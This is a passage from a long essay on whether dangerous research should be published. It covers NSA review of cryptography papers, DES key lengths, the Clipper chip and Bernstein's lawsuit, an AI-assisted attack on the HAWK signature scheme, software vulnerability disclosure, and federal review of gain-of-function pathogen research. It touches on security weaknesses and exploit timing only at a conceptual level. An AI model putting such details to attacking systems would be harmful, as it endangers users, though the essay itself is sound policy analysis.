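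None of the members sought a security clearance, so they could not examine the secret evidence that publication did harm. Schwartz suggested that they provisionally accept the harm on faith. In May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint and to postpone deciding whether it was desirable. By mid-September they still had not received the Justice Department's opinion, though the House subcommittee had published it and the NSA had known of it for two years. The House committee complained about this and said that the group was working from "unnameable threats".

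The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the field, before publication. The members rejected this, partly because they had no way to judge whether such secrecy was necessary. Instead they proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would promptly suggest any changes, with explanations "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

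Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in the field from its applications, that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report in support of controls. In *Cryptography*, a 1982 episode of the television programme The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, he said that he sent his own papers to the NSA anyway. He objected to a formal system because the agency could simply join researchers' mailing lists.

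By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security implications in two. It settled both cases with the authors. Schwartz, who had left the agency by then, said in April that it had blocked none of the first 35 papers, although a few authors had made minor changes. He hoped for only "some incremental advantage" from the system.

The NSA stood to lose from publication, but under voluntary review it could only try to persuade authors. An author who thought an objection was wrong could publish anyway, which limited the damage from unnecessary objections. But authors could also ignore justified objections, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would appear before it could respond. The small number of disputed papers is weak evidence about the danger across the field, because authors who expected trouble could avoid review.

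The NSA's earlier informal requests were less benign. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee in 1980 that the agency had caused three articles to disappear in the journal's first three years. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken a German cipher machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the agency for comment, and three months later someone telephoned to ask him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply but wanted "a decent reason". It is hard to see what danger the paper still posed after more than 40 years, though an outsider could not rule it out.

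In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, widened his warning to other sciences. He told scientists on two occasions that the government might impose restraint on publication if they did not practise it voluntarily. William Carey, who headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said that scientists had reacted "with consternation and disbelief". He guessed that scientific research accounted for perhaps one or two per cent of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. Stephen Bryen of the Defense Department, asked earlier about a similar estimate, had said that the government did not know the proportions.

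The voluntary review of cryptography lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### Key lengths and export licences

The NSA had more success with technical standards. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, which set standards for government computers, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed mainly at IBM. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. According to the declassified history, the NSA wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

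The table shows the effect of those choices. The times are for a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine of roughly that speed in 1998 for less than $250,000.

| Key length | Where it came from | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual limit for exported software in the early 1990s | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
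| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal for DES | 281 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's starting point | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |

In his 1979 speech, Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs judges this misleading at best. Inman later said that the aim had been to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. The NSA also helped make DES stronger in one respect. The designers of DES had protected it against a powerful attack that academic researchers published only around 1990, and IBM kept the reasons for the design secret at the NSA's request.

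American companies had little reason to fight the export rules at first, because they exported only about $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices in the 1979 financial year. By the 1990s they wanted to sell software with encryption worldwide, and the rules generally limited them to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

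### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret method, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key. Two agencies would each hold half of the key and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that officials could use to recover the key for that conversation.

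In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the government's Clipper encryption chip. Each chip sent a block of data that let officials decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long, so about one in every 65,536 random blocks would pass. A user could keep trying until the chip accepted a false block, and then talk with strong encryption that officials could not read. This defeated the purpose of the design, though it did not expose ordinary users to eavesdroppers. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, mainly because customers distrusted a system whose keys the government held, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.

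Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for an independent study. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, avoided the study group's main weakness because 13 of the committee's 16 members obtained clearances and heard the secret evidence. They concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy without that evidence, and that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. They took the government's concerns seriously and recommended relaxing the export controls step by step instead of abolishing them. But they opposed any law restricting encryption inside the United States, and thought companies should be able to export products as strong as DES easily.

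### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By then, officials had ruled in another case that a textbook containing encryption programs could be exported, but a computer disk with the same programs could not.

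Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, much as Harmon had advised 18 years earlier. After the government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, she ruled against those too. An appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to a judge's review. The full appeals court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government lifted the old limits on most commercial encryption. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a binding precedent, so the government avoided a final ruling on the power it had claimed, as it had in the *Progressive* case.

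The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. American software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and strong encryption was already available abroad. In 2015, years after the change, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the short keys once required for export, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### What the NSA lost and commerce gained

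Inman's later judgement is the best available evidence on the feared harm to intelligence. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was less dramatic than he had feared because foreign users had taken up the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who do use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages anyway. Neither man could give figures, and the NSA has kept most of the relevant evidence secret. The agency surely lost some intelligence, particularly once encryption became standard on phones and computers, but by then encryption was also protecting billions of ordinary users.

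Britain's experience gives a rough idea of what would have been lost if public-key cryptography had stayed secret. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, worked out its main ideas, which the British government kept secret until 1997. This makes Inman's 1980 testimony that academics had produced nothing new to the government more believable than it seemed to the House committee. But no bank or shop could use GCHQ's secret work, so online payments, private messages and secure software updates grew out of the published research.

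The NSA was protecting more than its own standing, because intelligence about foreign governments can benefit the whole country. But its position distorted how it weighed that benefit against the harm of weak encryption. The agency would feel the loss of every message it could no longer read, while the harm fell on banks, companies and their customers. When Inman visited California in the late 1970s, researchers there told him about a commercial need for encryption that his agency had hardly noticed. Hellman had argued in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Inman came to agree, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available.

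Hellman also criticised his own reasoning. He recalled thinking during the dispute, "Forget about what's right," because he believed he would never have a greater effect on society. He recognised the danger in this only after watching a documentary in which scientists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He would still have done most of what he did, but he vowed never again to decide what he wanted first and find reasons afterwards. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough to announce is also an interested party.

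### The attack on HAWK

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that adopted DES, now chooses the US government's main encryption standards largely by publishing candidate designs and letting cryptographers everywhere try to break them. One candidate was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, meant it to resist the quantum computers that could one day break RSA.

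On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. Its announcement, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. HAWK hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack exploits a symmetry in the numbers HAWK uses, which reduces the search for the key to searches in much smaller lattices. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), this cuts the estimated work of recovering a key by a factor of about four trillion, from 2^150 steps to 2^108, for the smaller of the two full-size versions, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the larger. A single server recovered a key for a much smaller test version within hours.

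Even 2^108 steps are far beyond any computer, and no working system depended on HAWK, but it no longer had the safety margin its designers had promised. They had helped check the result before it appeared. On 29 July they confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest step and withdrew HAWK from the competition, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Open scrutiny worked here as its supporters say it should, exposing a weak design before anyone relied on it. This was also an easy case for openness because publication gave criminals nothing to attack. Anthropic had its own reason to publish, since the result advertised its model.

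The choice is harder for encryption already in use. In late November 2026, amid rumours that AI had broken some of it, 21 cryptographers formed a group to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them, according to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that "protects the internet" (Alspach, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, 2026). They did not specify which cryptography, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer, quantum-resistant standards. The NSA and other agencies had issued urgent warnings the week before, and federal agencies were now pressing organisations to adopt those standards.

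## Software makers and the publication of security flaws

Researchers broke HAWK before anyone relied on it, but they find most software flaws in products that people already use. Publishing such a flaw informs users and attackers at the same time. Software makers therefore ask researchers to delay publication, but they also have a commercial reason to ask. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal estimated in 2005 that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products.

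### Silence, full disclosure and deadlines

Telling only the people who can repair or protect the software about a flaw would be ideal but rarely works, as information systems researchers Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham explain in an article for LSE Business Review. Nobody can clearly separate the people who should know from those who should not, and secrets leak. Repairs also take time to reach every computer, and attackers may already have found the flaw.

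Researchers who find a security flaw have handled it in three ways. Some stay silent, telling either nobody or only the maker, who then decides whether users ever hear of the flaw. Others practise full disclosure, publishing everything at once, sometimes with working attack code. Many turned to this in the 1990s because makers had ignored their private reports. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the maker privately and publish after an agreed delay. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from researchers to makers, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000.

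Companies preferred the phrase "responsible disclosure", and many used it to mean publishing a flaw only once a fix was ready, however long that took. By that definition, if a company left its customers exposed for a year and a researcher then published the flaw, only the researcher had behaved irresponsibly. Google's security staff made this complaint in July 2010 and proposed a 60-day limit for serious flaws. Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in its policy the same week but still opposed fixed deadlines.

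### Microsoft and "information anarchy"

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, published an essay called "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". Several worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, had done great damage that year. Culp argued that researchers had given the worms' writers the blueprints for them. He said an administrator could install a fix without knowing how the flaw worked, just as a patient can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

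eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* replied that Microsoft had a response centre but no "prevention center", and that Culp was blaming others for the company's mistakes. Another reply, in an archive of the debate at the University of Fribourg, worried that a new consensus on disclosure might go "a bit too far too soon".

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Code Red, the best-known of the worms, exploited. Many customers had still not installed the patch when the worm spread almost a month later. Keeping the details of the flaw secret would have helped them only if attackers could not have worked out the flaw from the patch.

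Culp's argument was stronger against ready-made attack code. In 2002, after Microsoft had fixed a flaw in its database software, the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated code that exploited it. In January 2003 the author of the Slammer worm used Litchfield's code as a template, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Litchfield publicly questioned whether he should publish such code again.

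By then Microsoft had also changed its practice. In November 2001 it joined five security firms in a plan to withhold technical details for 30 days after announcing a flaw, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features.

### Cisco and Michael Lynn

One of those five firms, Internet Security Systems (ISS), employed Michael Lynn, who found that attackers could take control of Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. In early July 2005, Cisco and ISS decided that he should not present this at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* reported that someone had cut 20 pages from the conference book by the opening day. Lynn resigned from ISS that morning and gave the talk.

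TechSpot's *Security researcher quits job to defy Cisco* reported fears that attackers would combine Lynn's findings with some of Cisco's source code, stolen in 2004, to build a devastating worm. Cisco had already repaired the flaw that Lynn demonstrated, but customers with older software were still exposed. The talk mainly showed that such an attack on a router was practical. Customers needed to know this to judge how urgently to update, though it could also help attackers decide where to look.

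The companies sued, and the next day Lynn and the organisers accepted a permanent injunction. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) called the talk "irresponsible public disclosure" and said Cisco objected to how Lynn had handled the flaw, not to his finding it. According to iTnews' *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws*, the companies relied in court on a claim that he had illegally obtained their intellectual property. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether the talk endangered anyone.

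According to Tech Monitor, several busy websites had copies of the slides within a day, including details Lynn had chosen to leave out on stage. The feared worm never appeared. Lynn had something to gain from the talk, which he ended by asking whether anyone could give him a job (Schneier, 2005, *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*). He later joined Juniper, Cisco's main rival. Cisco and ISS dropped their suit against Black Hat more than three months later, after wiping Lynn's material from Black Hat's computers.

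### Subway cards and car keys

In August 2008 three MIT students planned a talk at another Las Vegas conference on weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets. They had advertised it with an offer of free rides for life, and the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the authority asked the court to ban practical help for fare dodgers and to stop the students from "publicly stating or indicating" that someone had compromised the system's security. The second restriction would have protected the authority's reputation without preventing fare evasion.

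On 9 August, the day before the talk, a judge temporarily banned the disclosure of only that information which would materially help an attacker. By then the organisers had already handed out the slides on disc, and Dutch researchers had announced weaknesses in the type of chip used in the cards. *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (adamg, 2008) noted that the authority had also put the students' own documents into the public court record.

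Ten days later a second judge refused to extend the ban, because the authority was unlikely to win under the computer crime law it had cited. Silverglate (2008), in *A legal setback for Charlie*, called this a win for free speech, but the conference had already ended without the students' talk. By December the students were helping the authority to secure the system, according to news reports collected on *MBTA v. Anderson*, a page by one of them.

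Volkswagen had a better case. In June 2013 an English judge temporarily stopped Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing an unedited paper on Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that must identify itself before the engine will start. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the paper disclosed the chip's secret algorithm. Volkswagen feared that organised thieves would use it. The company could not send a repair to cars already on the road, because both the keys and the vehicles would need new chips.

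Garcia and his co-authors had told the chip's manufacturer about nine months before they planned to publish. They had worked out the algorithm from software that had been on sale online since 2009, so a determined thief could have done the same. The judge thought the software's origins were suspect and gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. If that sentence held the main danger, delaying the whole paper for two years was out of proportion, although Volkswagen had offered at the start to accept an edited version.

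### Does publication speed up repairs?

Lawsuits like these rested on guesses about how makers and attackers would behave. Economists have since measured both.

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly software makers repaired flaws in the early 2000s before and after the flaws became public. They found that disclosure made a repair nearly two and a half times as likely on any given day. If secret flaws had a 1% chance of repair each day, half would be repaired within 69 days, compared with 28 days at a 2.5% chance. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of open-source software, cites a separate estimate that immediate disclosure brings a repair forward by 35 days.

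These estimates depend on comparing similar flaws. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data from Arora's group and found that makers repaired privately reported flaws sooner than publicly disclosed ones. One likely reason is that researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, and makers repair those first. The post concludes that private reports took about 35% longer after adjustment, but this seems to be a misreading of its model. The model estimates the rate of repair, so a positive figure for private reports should mean faster repairs.

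A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute looked at 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that publishing attack code before a fix existed did not make companies hurry and gave criminals a head start. Announcing a flaw may therefore put useful pressure on a maker even where publishing attack code does not.

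### Does publication bring more attacks?

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users that researchers connect to the internet to record attacks. They checked the traffic reaching 14 honeypots for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to use only 44 of the flaws.

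The table shows the estimated change in attacks per computer per day. The first column of results gives the published averages, which compare changes from one period to the next across groups of flaws. But the study counts a fall in attacks on published flaws, from 2.24 a day to 0.28, as a rise. The second column corrects this error. The third comes from a regression that follows each flaw over time.

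| Event | Published average | With the sign corrected | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| The maker repairs a published flaw | −0.48 | 0.0 | +0.17 |
| The maker repairs a secret flaw, which also reveals it | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publication seems to have increased attacks, but probably by much less than the published average suggests. The effect of repairing a known flaw is unclear. Another model in the study, which accounts for time since publication, predicts that a repair prevents about 31 attacks a day. This is hard to believe because the honeypots recorded less than one attack per flaw per day on average.

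Patches also gave information to attackers, who could compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maker had changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, compared with 40 days when none did.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves earlier. Immediate publication did more to spread attacks in periods when researchers reported many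 flaws.

Secrecy does not protect users from attackers who already know about a flaw. Lemos's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* cites a 2012 paper on flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure, but attackers had already been using the flaws in secret for an average of about ten months. Silence would have meant fewer victims, but those victims would not have known about the danger.

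### Deadlines and bounties

A fixed deadline gives the maker time to prepare a repair without letting it block publication. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 with a model in which neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best for society. A maker pays for repairs, but its customers suffer most of the harm from attacks, so the maker tends to take too long to release a repair unless delay also hurts it.

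Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits the team with making that period standard. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft complained that customers would suffer, and a two-day extension would have done little harm. Project Zero soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers about to release a repair.

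Google competes with several of the companies whose flaws it publishes, so it can also gain from strict deadlines. But its Project Zero team applies the same deadline to Google's own products. Makers repaired 93% of the 376 flaws the team reported under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021, though other changes, such as automatic updates, probably also helped shorten it.

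Bug bounties, payments for privately reported flaws, gave researchers a reason to accept a delay in publication. Security firms also began to buy flaws and pass them to the makers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined two years of security alerts and found that such markets reduced both the risk that attackers would exploit a flaw and the number of attempts. An earlier version of the paper found later and fewer attacks but no reduction in that risk, so the evidence is firmer for the fall in attempts.

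Bounties do not guarantee quick repairs. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found that website owners took more than seven months on average to repair one common type of flaw reported through a volunteer platform. Some companies pay researchers only if they promise not to publish without permission, which gives those companies back the power to block publication that disclosure deadlines had taken away.

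### AI-found flaws in 2026

The 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand told The Decoder that this assumption no longer holds, because many people can now use similar AI models to search the same program for flaws. AI can also use a repair to create a working attack within 30 minutes, whereas the first attack in the honeypot study came after 16 days. Users who wait for a monthly update may be exposed for most of the month.

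Both changes favour shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a default deadline of 30 days for the most serious flaws its models find and 45 days for others, with earlier publication if a repair is released first. Makers who are close to a repair can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is 7 days.

But the people who repair software have not sped up as much as the people who report flaws. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) explains that a model can write a report at machine speed, while a maintainer still has to recreate the conditions and check whether anyone could exploit the flaw. Greg (2026), a contributor to a mailing list on open-source security, warned in April that AI was much better at finding flaws than at writing secure repairs. He argued that giving up embargoes,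 the agreed periods of silence, would only interrupt maintainers more often. Many maintainers are volunteers, so a deadline that puts fair pressure on Microsoft may overwhelm them. If Mitra and Ransbotham's finding still holds, full disclosure also does the most to spread attacks when there is a flood of reports.

Some developers have stopped relying on embargoes. According to a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026), Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux, predicted the end of embargoes and now releases fixes immediately, leaving unneeded details out of the public notes. Users get fixes sooner this way, but they may not realise which updates are urgent, and an attacker with an AI model can look for the missing details in the code.

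Governments have also begun to take part. After researchers published Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw, on 29 April 2026, American federal agencies had until 15 May to repair their systems, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse set up by the US government that checks flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps decide which to repair first. In the European Union, makers can still ask researchers to keep quiet, but since 11 September 2026 the law has required makers to tell the authorities about actively exploited flaws, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

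## Confidential federal review of risky pathogen research

A published method for making a virus more contagious stays dangerous until vaccines or drugs can counter it, whereas a software maker can repair a flaw after someone publishes it. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pays for much of the research on such viruses, mainly through the NIH. From 2017, HHS also decided confidentially which of the riskiest experiments it could fund. Scientists could publish their results, but the department did not say who had reviewed the projects or why it had approved them.

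The dispute concerns gain-of-function research of concern, which means experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or harder to counter. This is a type of dual-use research, meaning its results can be used to help or to harm.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

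The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments and did not resume them until early 2013, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Officials found no workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. When the board met again in early 2012, it had to choose whether to publish the papers in full or not at all. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the meeting through Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board. A foreign government considered one draft too sensitive to post or email. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, argued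 for publication.

The board reversed itself and backed both papers, though six members voted against Fouchier's. Imperiale was persuaded that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but on his way home he wondered what would happen if he was wrong.

This time the institution with the most at stake, the NIH, wanted openness. Collins and Fauci understood the science, but if the papers had been withheld, they would also have had to explain why the NIH had paid for work that was too dangerous to print. Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. His complaint does not prove their motives, and the public health argument was reasonable. More than 14 years later, nobody is known to have misused either paper.

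### The pause of 2014

Publication settled what to do with two finished papers, but not whether the government should fund more experiments like them. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated the risk of an accident from past infections among laboratory workers. They used a rate of about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in high-security American laboratories. If ten laboratories worked for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one infection would be

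1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

If one in ten such infections spread widely, the chance of an epidemic would be about 2%. That is a large risk if the epidemic could kill millions of people. But the estimate depends on whether the laboratories doing this work have accidents as often as the average laboratory. Prominent virologists said that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the data. Kawaoka added that his work had already been useful, for example by showing that countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine.

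That summer, government laboratories had three accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted to shipping a dangerous flu virus by mistake. In July, Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Some virologists responded with a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety rules. Each statement gathered hundreds of signatures.

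In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause also halted some harmless work. Undark reports that Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed to create a new virus.

### How the 2017 review worked

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for reviewing individual projects involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death in many of them. It becomes enhanced when someone makes it more transmissible or virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

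A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. If the NIH then wanted to fund it, NIH staff judged whether the work was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, they referred the proposal to a group in the department, which weighed the risks against the benefits and examined the safety plans. The group could recommend funding, refusal or changes, and the NIH made the final decision.

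This left the first and most important decision to an agency that already wanted to fund the project. For example, NIH staff decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, did not meet the definition, so the department's reviewers never assessed it. The staff may have applied the definition correctly, but no outsider could check before the work went ahead.

The framework was public, including a list of the fields reviewers should represent, from biosafety to law and ethics. HHS did not publish the reviewers' names, their assessments of risk and benefit, or the reasons for their decisions.

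### The 2019 approvals

In early 2019 a reporter for *Science* revealed that HHS had approved new experiments in the laboratories of Fouchier and Kawaoka under the framework without announcing the approvals.

*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) argued that the government should publish its assessment of such a project, including any dissenting views, before funding it. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins, made the same case to the federal advisory board that month. In his slides, *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research* (Inglesby, 2020), he also asked that the public have a chance to comment.

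Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that the NIH keeps its reviews of ordinary grants private. If the agency funds the wrong ordinary project, the public loses only the benefit of a better one, but the wrong experiment on a pandemic virus could kill people who never heard of the project. Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted most reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies, and they wanted state health authorities to approve each project, as Boston's health authorities had done for a high-security laboratory there.

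Their argument centered on when the department should disclose its decision. If it explains the decision only after the experiment, critics can no longer prevent the risk of an accident. Disclosure in advance also helps the department, because an outside expert might notice a safer way to answer the same question.

If the department's secrecy was meant to prevent misuse, it also covered the wrong information. The public could not read the government's reasons for funding the work, but could read the results in journals, which were far more dangerous. Inglesby and Lipsitch pointed out that the NIH requires scientists to publish the results of work it funds, and that genetic sequences in those results could help others recreate an enhanced virus. Journals may even expect authors to share their samples. The framework called for "responsible communication" of results but did not define the term.

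### Harassment, trade secrets and misuse

One argument for confidentiality is that reviewers might face harassment. This fear is reasonable because scientists in the field worry about personal attacks, and officials such as Fauci received death threats during the Covid-19 pandemic. Reviewers who expect abuse may refuse to serve, or may make the decision that will anger fewer people.

Inglesby and Lipsitch noted that the NIH names the members of its ordinary review panels, but those panels rarely attract public anger. The department could have listed the reviewers' expertise and types of employer without naming them, or named the whole group without saying how anyone voted. Fear of harassment is a reason to withhold reviewers' names, but it does not justify withholding the risk assessment.

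Researchers also have a legitimate interest in keeping unpublished ideas from rivals, who might do the experiment first. Inglesby and Lipsitch would have let the department leave out details that could hurt a team's competitive position, as long as readers could still follow the decision. When public safety and trade secrets conflicted, they put safety first. That seems right for experiments that could start a pandemic, especially when taxpayers fund them.

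The risk that disclosure would guide attackers is harder to dismiss. An assessment that explains why an experiment is dangerous may show them which research is worth copying, an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Disclosure before funding would reveal ideas earlier, and would also reveal those the department rejected as too dangerous. For rejected projects, it may be safe to publish only a short notice that omits the pathogen and the purpose.

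But most approved projects would end in a published paper, so announcing them mainly means that people learn of them sooner. The department could also describe the likely harm, the chance of an accident and the precautions without revealing the method. Inglesby and Lipsitch did not want to move the work into secret government laboratories, because other countries might then suspect a weapons programme.

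### An applicant's view

The confidential process also frustrated the researchers it might have protected. Undark interviewed a scientist who asked to remain anonymous for fear of a public backlash. In February 2022 the scientist's team applied to the NIH to study why certain natural mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread. The team had put the mutations into a weakened version of the original virus, and neither the weakened virus nor its mutated version grew as well as the original.

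Expert reviewers thought the project worth funding, but the NIH referred it to the department over the team's objections. The department's reviewers asked for many safety documents but supplied no template, so the team had to guess what they wanted. The team spent hundreds of hours on the application. In July 2024, 29 months after applying, it learned that the department's reviewers had rejected the project, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

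This account comes from one side, and the department did not answer questions about the details. Imperiale, who read a description of the project for Undark, said he would need more information to judge whether it was research of concern, but that the review had taken too long. Published decisions from earlier cases would have shown the team what reviewers considered risky and what changes they accepted.

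### What the auditors found

In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's reviews. By July 2025 the NIH had referred only four projects to the department. Three became acceptable for funding after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the department did not fund the fourth. If both accounts are complete, the fourth was probably the project on Covid-19 mutations.

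Judging by these numbers, the reviewers seem to have done more than approve whatever the NIH sent them. But four referrals in more than seven years do not show whether the NIH referred every project it should have. At Fauci's former institute, an applicant whose project needed the department's review could remove the risky part or submit a new proposal instead of going through it. That may have made some research safer, but the count would not include those cases. The NIH also supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of that work would not have enhanced a pandemic pathogen, so this figure is not directly comparable with the four referrals.

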